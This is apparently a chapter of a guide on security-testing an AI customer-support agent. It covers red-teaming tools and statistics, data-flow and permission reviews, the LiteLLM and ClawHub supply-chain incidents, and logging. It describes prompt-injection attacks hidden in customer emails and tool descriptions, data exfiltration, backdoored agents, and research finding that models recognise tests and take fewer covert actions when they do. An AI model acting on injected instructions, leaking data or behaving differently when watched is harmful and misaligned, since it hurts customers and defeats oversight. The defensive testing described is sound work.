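A test can involve three language models, which NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) calls the adversarial model, the target and the grader.

The target can be the model alone or the whole application. The retailer might test several models alone to decide which one to use. Before launch, it should test the whole application, because the application's instructions, tools and filters can make an attack easier or harder.

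### One test of the support system

The retailer could use promptfoo, an open-source tool, to test whether text in a customer's email can cause a refund that its policy forbids. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists four main settings: the target, a description of the target's purpose, plugins that write malicious inputs, and strategies for delivering those inputs.

1. **Define failure.** The test fails if the system calls the refund tool for an order that doesn't qualify. A reply that promises a refund without calling the tool is a different failure, so the retailer counts it separately.
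2. **Build a safe copy.** The copy contains invented customers and orders. Its refund service records requests but pays nothing.
3. **Generate the emails.** The retailer describes the system's purpose and the refund policy, and the tool writes 100 emails. One might complain about a late parcel and include a sentence that pretends to come from the shop's staff. An employee reads a sample to check that the emails really test the refund rule.
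4. **Send them.** The system processes each email ten times, because its reply can vary. The retailer resets the orders after each run so that one refund can't affect the next.
5. **Judge the results.** A short program checks the refund service's records for forbidden requests.
6. **Report and repair.** Say the program finds 20 forbidden refunds in 1,000 runs, all from four of the emails. The retailer adds a check in ordinary code that rejects ineligible orders, then repeats the test with the same emails and some new ones.

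A forbidden refund is easy to detect because it leaves a record. If the system only promises a refund, a person or program has to interpret the reply. Where possible, the retailer should define failures by what the system did. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes an agent-testing tool that evaluates observable outcomes in this way.

### Fixed and generated attacks

The tool garak relies heavily on collections of known attacks. By default, it runs every group of tests and asks for ten replies to each prompt, according to garak. The retailer can give two models the same prompts and compare the results directly. But a general collection doesn't cover the retailer's refund policy, and a developer may have trained its model to refuse well-known prompts.

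A newer model won't necessarily do better on a fixed collection of attack prompts. In one of garak's examples, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to instructions in encoded text than an older GPT-3 model. The older model was probably worse at decoding the text.

Promptfoo writes attacks for the application being tested. Its *Architecture* page explains that a cloud service generates the first attack, and the tool then uses the target's replies to write follow-up attacks. The tool stops when an attack succeeds or it reaches the attempt limit. This suits the refund test, but each run may produce different prompts, so the retailer should save them before comparing two versions of its system.

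Webster, who co-founded promptfoo, describes garak's attacks as static in *Promptfoo vs Garak* and recommends promptfoo for custom applications. This overstates the contrast, because garak's own documentation also lists adaptive tests. However, the adaptive test it describes in most detail is a prototype that uses a small, old model to provoke toxic replies.

Specialists can build their own tests in PyRIT by combining prompt datasets, converters that rewrite prompts, and scorers that evaluate replies, as Microsoft's *User Guide* explains. An attack can also be a conversation in which each message depends on the last reply. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a review by an industry association, found that PyRIT doesn't itself model an agent's permissions or run its tools. To test refunds, the retailer would have to connect PyRIT to its own safe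 copy of the system.

The review also says that PyRIT has no official curated library of attack patterns. Microsoft's guide does offer ready-made datasets and standard test scenarios, so the review probably means that PyRIT lacks a library organised by type of attack on agents.

In 2024, Giskard's open-source scanner used one language model to write rules for an application from its description, and another to write attacks meant to break those rules. The company's commercial product now includes an automated audit that explores an agent, lists risks relevant to its purpose and runs attacks based on those risks, according to Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026).

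| Tool | Owner | Main source of attacks | Access needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Known attacks, with some adaptive tests | A local model or an interface that returns text | Comparing models on known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Datasets and conversations that the tester assembles | A model, web service or web page | Specialists who build their own tests |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | Attacks written for the application | A model, web service, web page or custom code | Repeated tests of a particular application |
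| Giskard | Giskard | Attacks based on a description or exploration of the application | A connection to the model or agent | Teams that want a guided audit |

None of these tools replaces a determined human attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attack prompts. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An automated tool limited to a small number of attempts will find less than these experts did, so its success rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

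### Who owns the tools

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, the company behind the tool, and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform for agents. The purchase still depended on closing conditions, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the terms. The project's code page now lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, and a copy of that page dates the change to 16 March.

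OpenAI has since made promptfoo more central to its business. In June it began winding down its own evaluation product and recommended promptfoo as the replacement. It also sells a managed red-teaming service to large customers, according to OpenAI's *Red teaming*.

OpenAI therefore owns a tool that customers may use to compare its models with competitors' models. OpenAI could favour its own models without falsifying results, for example by adding new attacks more slowly when they work well on those models. The purchase is not evidence that it has done so. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promise to keep the tool open source and to support many providers.

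The open licence provides some protection, because outsiders can read the code and continue an independent version. It provides less for the attacks that the cloud service generates, because users can't inspect a remote service as they can a program on their own machine. The retailer should also find out what data the service receives, since the project's claim that ordinary evaluations run locally doesn't cover generating attacks.

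Two of the other tools raise similar questions. NVIDIA publishes models and sells the hardware that runs them, and Microsoft has built PyRIT into its commercial testing service. Giskard has an interest in selling audits, though it has no large model business to protect. The retailer can reduce its dependence on any one company by running a second tool with a different owner and keeping every reply for its own staff to check. It can also replace promptfoo's judge with another model, including one that runs on its own machines.

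### The 2024 comparison

Brokman and colleagues tested four open-source scanners in the second half of 2024: garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval, Meta's suite, which focuses on insecure code. They sent about 5,000 attack prompts to four language models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' judges.

The table shows their results for GPT-4o on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Each scanner used its own prompts and judge.

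| Scanner | Number of prompts | Reported success rate | Judge's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

Giskard's report made GPT-4o look fairly resistant, while garak's made it look easy to break. The judges' errors are too small to explain the gap, so it must come largely from the prompts. Success rates from different scanners therefore can't be compared.

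The scanners that relied on fixed prompts reported more successes than those that generated their own. This is weak evidence against adaptive attacks, because PyRIT's adaptive conversations made up only 20 of the prompts in the study, and they succeeded against GPT-4o 45% of the time by PyRIT's own count. Brokman and colleagues also left out attacks that a person develops with PyRIT's help.

The judges made many mistakes. In the worst case, one of garak's judges had a margin of error of 26%, which corresponded to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. One rule treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, including one that expressed willingness to produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

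Language models made different mistakes as judges. One classed a reply as a refusal even though the reply went on to give the harmful advice. In another test, the model that wrote the rules added a made-up requirement that the application include a reporting mechanism for users, so the judge marked a good refusal as a failure.

Brokman and colleagues concluded that language-model judges were more reliable than fixed rules, and that PyRIT's were the best. The ranking of PyRIT over Giskard seems doubtful because several of the published error figures are implausibly small, including one of 0.01%, which is too small to measure with about 1,000 labelled replies. If these figures are fractions misprinted as percentages, Giskard's simple average is slightly better than PyRIT's.

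All four target models are now old, and garak has moved from version 0.9 to 0.15, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The finding about judges still matters because every current tool depends on a judge.

### What a judge's errors do to the results

Let q be the true share of attacks that succeed. As before, r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate. The tool will report a success rate of

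reported rate = r·q + f·(1 − q)

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The tool therefore reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Of the cases it flags, 73% are false.

Such a judge can also hide an improvement. If the retailer's repair halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%, because most of the flags were false.

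If the retailer knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

q = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

With the figures above, this gives 2% again, but a small error in f changes the answer a great deal. The same reported rate implies a true rate of 3.1% if f is 4%, and 0.8% if f is 6%. Labelling 200 failed attacks by hand would leave a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points on f, which is too large to tell these cases apart. Reading the 67 flagged replies would be quicker. It might take an hour and would remove the false alarms, but the two successes that the judge missed would still be among the 933 unread replies.

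Some projects now measure their judges. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes tests on replies that people and language models have labelled. It ranks each judge by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Garak calls a score above 0.8 excellent and one between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate. It hasn't evaluated every judge.

The F1 score depends on the share of labelled replies that are successes. If half are successes, the judge in the example would have a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 0.92, which is excellent. In the retailer's test, where only 2% are successes, the same judge would have a precision of 27% and an F1 score of 0.41, which is barely moderate. The retailer should therefore look for a judge's recall and false positive rate, which are easier to apply to its own system.

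### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier for 100 attempts, and 95% for 300. A customer with a script could send 300 emails in a few minutes, so a failure rate that sounds low for one email may be unacceptable for a system that pays out money.

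The success rate that testers report depends on whether they count replies or prompts. If every prompt works 1% of the time and the tool sends each one ten times, about 1% of the replies will be successes, but nearly 10% of the prompts will succeed at least once. Both figures are correct, but a buyer has to know which one a vendor used.

The same average success rate can also result from very different weaknesses. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt works once in 100 tries, or that one prompt in 100 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, repeating one randomly chosen prompt will probably achieve nothing, but an attacker who finds the right prompt can keep reusing it. The retailer therefore needs to try many different prompts to find the attacks that always work, and to collect many replies to each prompt to find those that work only occasionally. If a prompt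 works 1% of the time, the retailer has about a 90% chance of missing it with ten replies, and would need 299 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Sending every prompt 299 times would be expensive. A cheaper method is to send each prompt ten times, then spend the remaining budget on prompts that succeeded once or came close, and on variations of them. The success rate from this second stage will be higher than for ordinary attacks, so the retailer should report it separately.

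### Coverage and clean reports

Suppose the retailer tests six weaknesses with five ways of delivering an attack, in four languages, which makes 120 combinations. It sends ten prompts for each combination, or 1,200 in total, and none succeeds.

If the prompts were independent and represented the attacks the system will face, the overall failure rate would probably be below 0.25%. But attackers don't choose combinations at random. For any single combination, the retailer has only ten trials, all without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The system could be very vulnerable to one kind of attack in Polish, for example, and the overall result would barely show it.

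The retailer should therefore report results for each combination and send more prompts where a successful attack would do the most harm. An attack that obtains an improper refund matters more than one that produces a rude reply. The report should also list what the retailer didn't test. If the retailer never tested attachments, the clean result doesn't apply to them.

A broken test can also report no flaws. If the connection to the model fails and the tool receives empty replies, a judge that looks for harmful text will find none. Garak includes a dummy target that always returns nothing, so testers can see how the judges handle empty replies. The retailer can also include a few harmless emails with known correct answers, and a deliberately vulnerable target that should fail if the test is working.

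*Red teaming*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, warns that a pass "is evidence, not a guarantee". A useful report gives the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools, as well as the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether its result still applies.

### Regression tests

When an attack succeeds, the retailer should keep the prompt and send it again after every change. This is a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. A new base model, another round of fine-tuning or a reworded instruction can bring back an old fault.

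Developers already run regression tests on ordinary software. Microsoft's RAMPART tool, which builds on PyRIT, lets engineers write attack scenarios as standard Python tests. Webster writes that teams often run a small set of tests on each proposed change and a full scan every night.

One clean run doesn't prove that a repair worked, because a model's replies vary. If an attack succeeded 20% of the time before the repair, ten new attempts would all fail about 11% of the time even if the repair did nothing. With 14 attempts, this chance drops below 5%. Testing a repair against an attack that rarely succeeded takes many more attempts.

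A new judge can also give different verdicts, which can look like a change in the system. OpenAI's June guide to moving to promptfoo advises users to check any recreated judge, especially a language model, before relying on it for regression decisions. The retailer can keep the old replies and have the new judge grade them. Because the replies are the same, any change in the verdicts can't come from the system's behaviour.

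Regression tests become less informative as developers work to pass them. A developer might add an instruction that blocks the exact wording of 50 saved emails but not a close variation. The retailer can keep some attacks hidden from the developers and write new ones regularly. It should also keep the old ones, which take little effort to run and catch mistakes that new attacks may miss.

### Models that recognise tests

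A model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for people. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

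This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or that they then behave differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of both. It studied whether models took covert actions against their instructions. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and experiments that changed this awareness showed that being aware of a test reduced covert actions.

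Those experiments studied models that hid their own actions, while the retailer is mostly worried about outsiders' instructions, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a refund test. The direction of the effect is still a problem, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

The retailer's test could be easy to recognise if the orders had numbers such as 12345, every customer was called Test User, and every email contained an attack. A better test would start from real customer emails, with the personal details masked, and insert attacks into only a few of them. The copy of the order database should contain ordinary amounts and dates.

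To check whether the test emails look real, the retailer can mix them with real ones and ask a language model which are which. If the model does much better than chance, the test emails need more work. The retailer can also run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If more attacks succeed in the realistic setting, the artificial test understated the risk, although the difference could also be because the attacks fit more naturally into real emails.

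If the retailer can see the model's reasoning, checking it for remarks about tests can help. Finding none is weak evidence that the model is behaving as it would in real use, because a model can respond to features of a test without mentioning them. Tests will always differ somewhat from real use, which is one reason to keep monitoring the system after launch.

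## Checking the application, its libraries and its tools

An attack prompt does no harm until the support system acts on the model's reply, for example by querying the database or paying a refund. The retailer can inspect the ordinary code that carries out those actions. That code should treat every reply as if an attacker had written it, because the model may copy part of a malicious email into its reply or follow a hidden instruction when it writes a tool call. A backdoor could have the same effect.

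Web developers treat anything a visitor types into a form as untrusted and check it before using it. The retailer's application should do the same with the model's replies, even if the model has passed every attack test.

### Following data through the code

Data-flow analysis looks for places where untrusted text reaches a dangerous operation without a check. Sun, Kang and colleagues applied it to MCP servers in *VIPER-MCP* (2026). The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools this way. The scanner works without running the code:

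1. It marks the sources, where untrusted text enters the program. In the support system, these include customers' emails, retrieved pages and the model's replies.
2. It marks the dangerous operations, called sinks, such as running a shell command or querying a database.
3. It maps how values move through the program, including from one function to another.
4. It looks for paths from a source to a sink and discards any that pass through a suitable check.
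5. It reports the remaining paths with their locations in the code.

Suppose the model replies with an order number, and the application pastes it into a database query. An attacker who controls the reply could replace the number with text that changes the query to return other customers' orders. The scanner would report the path from the reply to the query.

| Where the reply goes | What could go wrong | Usual repair |
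|---|---|---|
| Database query | The reply changes the query | Send the values separately from the query text |
| Shell command | The reply starts another program | Call one fixed program directly, with checked values |
| Web page | The reply runs a script in an employee's browser | Convert special characters so that the browser displays them as text |
| Web request | The reply selects an address inside the retailer's network | Permit only listed addresses |

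Simple versions of this analysis can be fairly precise. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns, flagged 41 MCP servers, and a manual check found four false alarms. This gives a precision of 90%, which doesn't measure how many flaws Semgrep missed. The manual check also counted an alarm as correct if an unchecked value could reach a dangerous operation, whether or not a model would ever send a harmful value.

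### When a model sits in the middle

A scanner can follow a value through ordinary code because each line determines what happens to it. It can't follow a value through a model, because no line of code determines which parts of an email, for example, will affect the model's reply. If the scanner treats the reply as safe, it stops following the path there and reports nothing. If it treats the reply as a new source of untrusted data, it finds the rest of the path but can't determine whether an attacker could get the model to write the harmful text.

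Sun and colleagues write that an attack can fail to reach a flaw if the model chooses a different tool or refuses to write the value the attack needs, or if the tool's code blocks or changes that value. Their program therefore tests each alert. A language model writes requests, an agent processes them, and the server records whether the untrusted text reaches the dangerous operation. The program uses these results to improve the next request.

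The retailer should repair the path even if no request succeeds, because its next model may behave differently and most of the repairs in the table take only a few lines of code.

Data-flow analysis also misses harmful uses of a permitted action. If a hidden instruction leads the model to request a refund for a real order, every value is valid and reaches the refund service as the programmer intended. Finding this problem requires reviewing what the system is allowed to do.

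### What the system can read, change and send

Say the retailer has added a parcel tracker, written by an outside developer, that fetches pages from delivery companies. A permission review starts by listing what each tool can do:

| Tool | What it can read | What it can change | Where it can send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | All incoming emails | The status of an email | Any email address |
| Order database | Every customer's details and orders | Nothing | Nowhere outside the system |
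| Refund service | Payments | Refunds of any amount | The payment provider |
| Parcel tracker | Web pages | Nothing | Any web address |

Each permission has a reasonable purpose, but together they allow an attacker to obtain customer records by email. The system can read text written by an attacker, look up other customers, and send the results to someone outside the organization. An email about a late parcel could contain a hidden instruction to look up another customer and include that person's address in the reply.

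Removing the system's access to other customers' records is a better defense than letting it reply only to the sender, which fails because the attacker is the sender. The application can add the sender's email address to every database query itself, so the model can't choose whose orders it receives. The same hidden instruction then returns only the attacker's own orders.

| Permissions | What the attacker can obtain |
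|---|---|
| All of those listed above | Any customer's records |
| Replies restricted to the sender | Any customer's records |
| Database restricted to the sender's orders | Their own orders, or those of a customer whose address they forge |
| Both restrictions, with the tracker limited to delivery companies' websites | Their own orders |

The last row deals with forged addresses. If an attacker forges another customer's address, the database returns that customer's orders, but the reply goes to the real customer. The tracker needs a limit too, because the model could put the orders in the web address of a request to the attacker's website.

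These limits also help against a backdoored model. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to retrieve stored user details and send them out in requests that looked like ordinary searches. They note that a strict list of permitted connections reduces the risk of such leaks.

### Scanning libraries for known flaws

The application also runs code from dozens of libraries, many of which the retailer never chose, because a library can require others that are installed automatically. The conventional vulnerability scanner described earlier, also called a dependency scanner, checks these indirect dependencies too. It takes few resources to run and is reliable for known flaws, so the retailer should run it on every change and at least daily. Daily scans are needed because someone may publish a flaw in a library that hasn't changed.

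It misses unpublished flaws, which matters most when an attacker takes over a trusted library, because many users install the attacker's new version before anyone has examined it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. People install it about 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public source of Python libraries, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions that stole passwords, access keys and other credentials.

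The attackers got into LiteLLM's build system through a compromised version of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain that the system used Trivy without pinning its version and ran it in an environment that also held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the main branch of LiteLLM's source code, so a review of that code would not have revealed the attack.

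FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a mistake by the attackers exposed malware in LiteLLM. A plugin in an engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it also started Python, so it kept launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI.

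Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46. PyPI reports that it quarantined the versions, blocking further downloads, 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. PyPI's figure is probably right, because it imposed the quarantine itself and dates the first user report to 79 minutes after upload, well after the attack ended according to the other accounts.

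The download counts differ for the same reason. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 over its shorter period. Neither figure is a count of victims. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depend on LiteLLM, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

Openwall (2026), a security project, reproduced the advisory. The Python advisory database had published it at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload and, by PyPI's figures, about three hours after the quarantine. A dependency scanner that relied on this advisory could have found machines with the malware but could not have prevented any installations.

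Pinning dependencies could have protected users from the LiteLLM attack. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every library, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects anything else. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes LiteLLM's statement that the attack did not affect customers who ran its official packaged server, because that server pins its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned.

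PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore versions less than, say, three days old. Three days would have been more than enough here. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so the retailer needs a way to exempt them. It also relies on someone else finding the malware during the wait. Researchers would still scan new packages, but the engineer whose machine crashed would not have installed this one.

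The retailer should pin its scanners as well, and run them where they can't reach passwords or publishing credentials.

### Checking tools and skills

A tool can cause harm through its description as well as its code. A model decides when to use a tool by reading the description that an MCP server provides. *A First Look* found six suspicious descriptions in one registry. One included an instruction for the model to finish its task and then call another tool, which marks an email as handled. In the support system, such an instruction could hide a complaint that nobody had answered.

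*MCP-DPT* describes MCP-Scan and Cisco's MCP Scanner, which check MCP tools for problems such as hidden instructions. Similar scanners exist for skills, which are folders of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. The retailer has only a few tools, so an employee can also read every tool description in full. Any mention of other tools, instruction to keep something secret or request for unrelated data needs an explanation.

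A tool can change after it has been approved. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (2026) requests a server's list of tools, requests it again 30 seconds later or after using a tool, and compares the names and a hash of each tool's input format. This can't catch a change made the following week. The retailer should save a hash of the whole approved list, including the descriptions, and compare it with a hash of the current list each time the system connects. If the hashes differ, the application should block the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

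A tool's code can also change while its description stays the same. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner, using only its fixed rules, on a set of servers that included tampered ones. The scanner flagged 15.9% of malicious sessions and 16.3% of harmless ones, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. It checked only the list of tools and missed reworded instructions and changes confined to the code. If the parcel tracker runs on its developer's machine, the retailer can't inspect its code. Running a pinned copy on the retailer's own machines would be safer.

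That copy should run in isolation, with access to the delivery companies' websites but not to the order database or any passwords. Skills need isolation even more because, according to Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, an installed skill can act with all of the agent's authority. But isolating a tool's code doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the tool's description, so the retailer still has to read the description.

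### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported that it had audited all 2,857 skills there and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. An AI agent narrates the report, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, about 8%. Koi sells protection against such software and gives no error rate for its audit.

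It attributes 335 of the original 341 skills to a single campaign. These skills posed as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and their instructions told the user to install another program first. That program stole passwords and other data. For Windows, the attackers put it in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners couldn't open.

Of the other six skills, two hid a command for remote access in otherwise working code, and one, a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website. A reader who checked only the installation instructions would have missed these three. But a rule against installing any outside program a skill requests, unless someone has verified its source, would have stopped the main campaign.

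ClawHub's own scanners flagged far more skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanners classed 46.8% as suspicious, compared with 23% and 6% on two other marketplaces. The researchers then compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them, because a command that looks suspicious on its own may make sense as part of the project. Of 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and project, only 15 still looked suspicious.

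This doesn't contradict Koi's findings, because the comparison covers only skills with a GitHub project, and ClawHub hosts skills itself. An attacker could also write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Holzbauer and colleagues' result is better evidence that the scanners raise many false alarms than that malicious skills are rare.

### How well skill scanners work

Published error rates for skill scanners vary widely. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) used skills from sources excluded from its training data. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced the scanner SkillFortify and tested it on the paper's own benchmark.

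| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system | 85% | 8% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |
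| SkillFortify's own benchmark | SkillFortify | 92.6% | 0% |

SkillFortify's perfect score on benign skills came from 270 examples generated to contain nothing malicious. Real skills often run programs and connect to the internet for good reasons, and the paper acknowledges that they would be a harder test. In the independent test, SkillFortify flagged half of them.

Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in the other, but the tests used different settings and different skills. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert as a detection, a threshold they had chosen using other skills from the same sources. The retailer can't assume either rate would apply to the skills it wants to install.

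Truong-Le and colleagues' own system also tries each skill in a sandbox. An agent follows the skill's instructions with invented data, skips any step that could do harm, and records what it did and skipped. Language models then judge the evidence. When they had only the skill's contents, they caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. With the sandbox records as well, they caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. When the results of a static scan were added, they caught 68 and still wrongly flagged five.

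The sandbox records clearly helped, but part of the advantage over Cisco's scanner may come from using a much larger language model. Each sandbox run lasted at most five minutes, so a skill that delays its malicious behavior for longer could go undetected. If 8% of skills are malicious, as in Koi's later count, about 47% of this system's alarms would be correct, compared with about 13% for Cisco's default scanner.

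Combining scanners' verdicts isn't straightforward either. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked, or 38%. Only 446 were flagged by all three. Two people with security experience then labelled 180 skills, chosen from 276 whose exact files were available. Against these labels, the scanners caught 22% to 61% of the skills that deserved a warning, and 51% to 75% of their alarms were correct. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved a warning. The labels covered any concern that needed human review, so many of the missed skills may have been carelessly written rather than malicious.

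For a company that needs only a few skills, reading them is probably more reliable than choosing among these scanners. A scanner can still flag suspicious lines for the reader.

### Finding flaws with AI

Language models can also help find accidental flaws in code. Sun and colleagues built a program in which data-flow analysis finds a possible flaw and a language model tries to prove that an attacker could exploit it. They scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP servers and used working attacks to confirm 106 previously unknown flaws. By the time they published, 67 of these had CVE numbers, identifiers in the public catalogue of software flaws.

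In a comparison with two earlier tools, the program had a false positive rate of 0% and missed 7.7% of flaws. The other tools had false positive rates of 24.6% and 43.1%, and missed between 63.8% and 73.1% of flaws. The program reports a flaw only after an attack has worked, which is a large part of why it had no false positives. A model that reads code and lists possible flaws doesn't prove that they are real, so someone has to check each one.

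The results cover three kinds of flaw: running unintended commands, requesting unintended web addresses, and opening unintended files. The program doesn't look for faults in authentication or settings. It also wouldn't find a refund rule that approves the wrong orders, because recognising that mistake requires knowing the retailer's policy.

A developer who knows what the application should do must therefore verify each report, preferably by repeating the attack on the safe copy of the system. That developer can also fix the code and add the attack to the regression tests. A fix that a model suggests needs the same review as any other change, because it could block the demonstrated attack but leave another path open.

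If the flaw is in the parcel tracker, its maintainer has to fix it for all users. Sun and colleagues reported their findings to the affected developers, but a report or a CVE number doesn't mean a fix exists. Until there is one, the retailer can switch the tool off or repair its own copy. A dependency scanner that searches only for CVE numbers would also miss the 39 confirmed flaws that don't have one.

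## Monitoring the system in use

After launch, the support system reads emails from people outside the retailer and whatever the parcel tracker fetches that day. Earlier checks could not have included this material. The retailer can log it, along with the tool calls that follow and the exact model version that makes them.

### What only real use shows

A reply can look normal while the model calls a tool to request a refund for someone else's order, so the retailer needs to log every tool call as well as every reply.

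Network logs provide a second record of what happened, one that the model doesn't write. If the server connects to an unfamiliar address and the connection matches a tool call, the retailer should examine the model and its most recent input. If no tool call matches, other code on the server opened the connection, perhaps malware in a library. However, Microsoft points out that AI software often has a legitimate reason to request cloud credentials, so the same request from malware can look routine in the logs.

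Unusual cost or volume can also indicate a problem. If an email usually leads to three tool calls and one leads to 60, someone should read that email. Daily totals are less sensitive. If the retailer normally pays 40 refunds a day and the refunds are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6. A day with 65 refunds would be about four standard deviations above average, but three improper refunds a day would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

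### A log record for the support system

The application should write one record for each email it processes. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 14 October, 09:12, request 48213 | Which events belong together |
| Input | The email, its sender and a hash of each attachment | Whether the email contained an instruction or an odd phrase |
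| Retrieved content | Returns policy, version 12; tracker page, hash 77c2… | What else the model had read |
| Instructions and template | Version 31, hash a90e… | Whether the retailer's own text had changed |
| Model | Fine-tuned model, hash 5d1b…, 4-bit copy | Which entry in the bill of materials to check |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; date given to the model | The conditions needed to repeat the request |
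| Tool calls | Refund service, version 2.4, order 7731, £84 | What the model asked for |
| Checks | Monitor passed; approval automatic | Whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| Result and reply | Refund 9910 paid; text sent to the customer | Whether the reply matches the actions |
| Network and cost | Payment provider only; 3,100 tokens | Connections or work that the tool calls don't explain |

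Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.

Say the system has refunded an order that didn't qualify. An employee finds the record by its refund number and repeats the request 20 times on the safe copy, using the recorded versions and settings. The forbidden refund occurs in 17 of the 20 runs. The employee then changes one component at a time until the forbidden refund stops occurring.

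| Change that stops the refund | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| An ordinary email replaces the customer's | A hidden instruction or a trigger in the email |
| The employee removes one retrieved document | That document, and whoever added it |
| The reviewed chat template replaces the current one | The template |
| Full-precision weights replace the 4-bit copy | The compression step |
| assistant-8b replaces the fine-tuned model | The ticket archive |
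| The model receives a different date | A backdoor that depends on the date |

If the log contains no tool call for the refund, the model probably didn't request it, and the employee should check the application code and who holds its passwords. If a fault occurs in only one run in 100, the employee would need to repeat the run several hundred times for each change. The record also has to include the date given to the model, because a safe copy that always used a date in 2025 could not reproduce a backdoor that starts in 2026.

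### A backdoor that waits for a date

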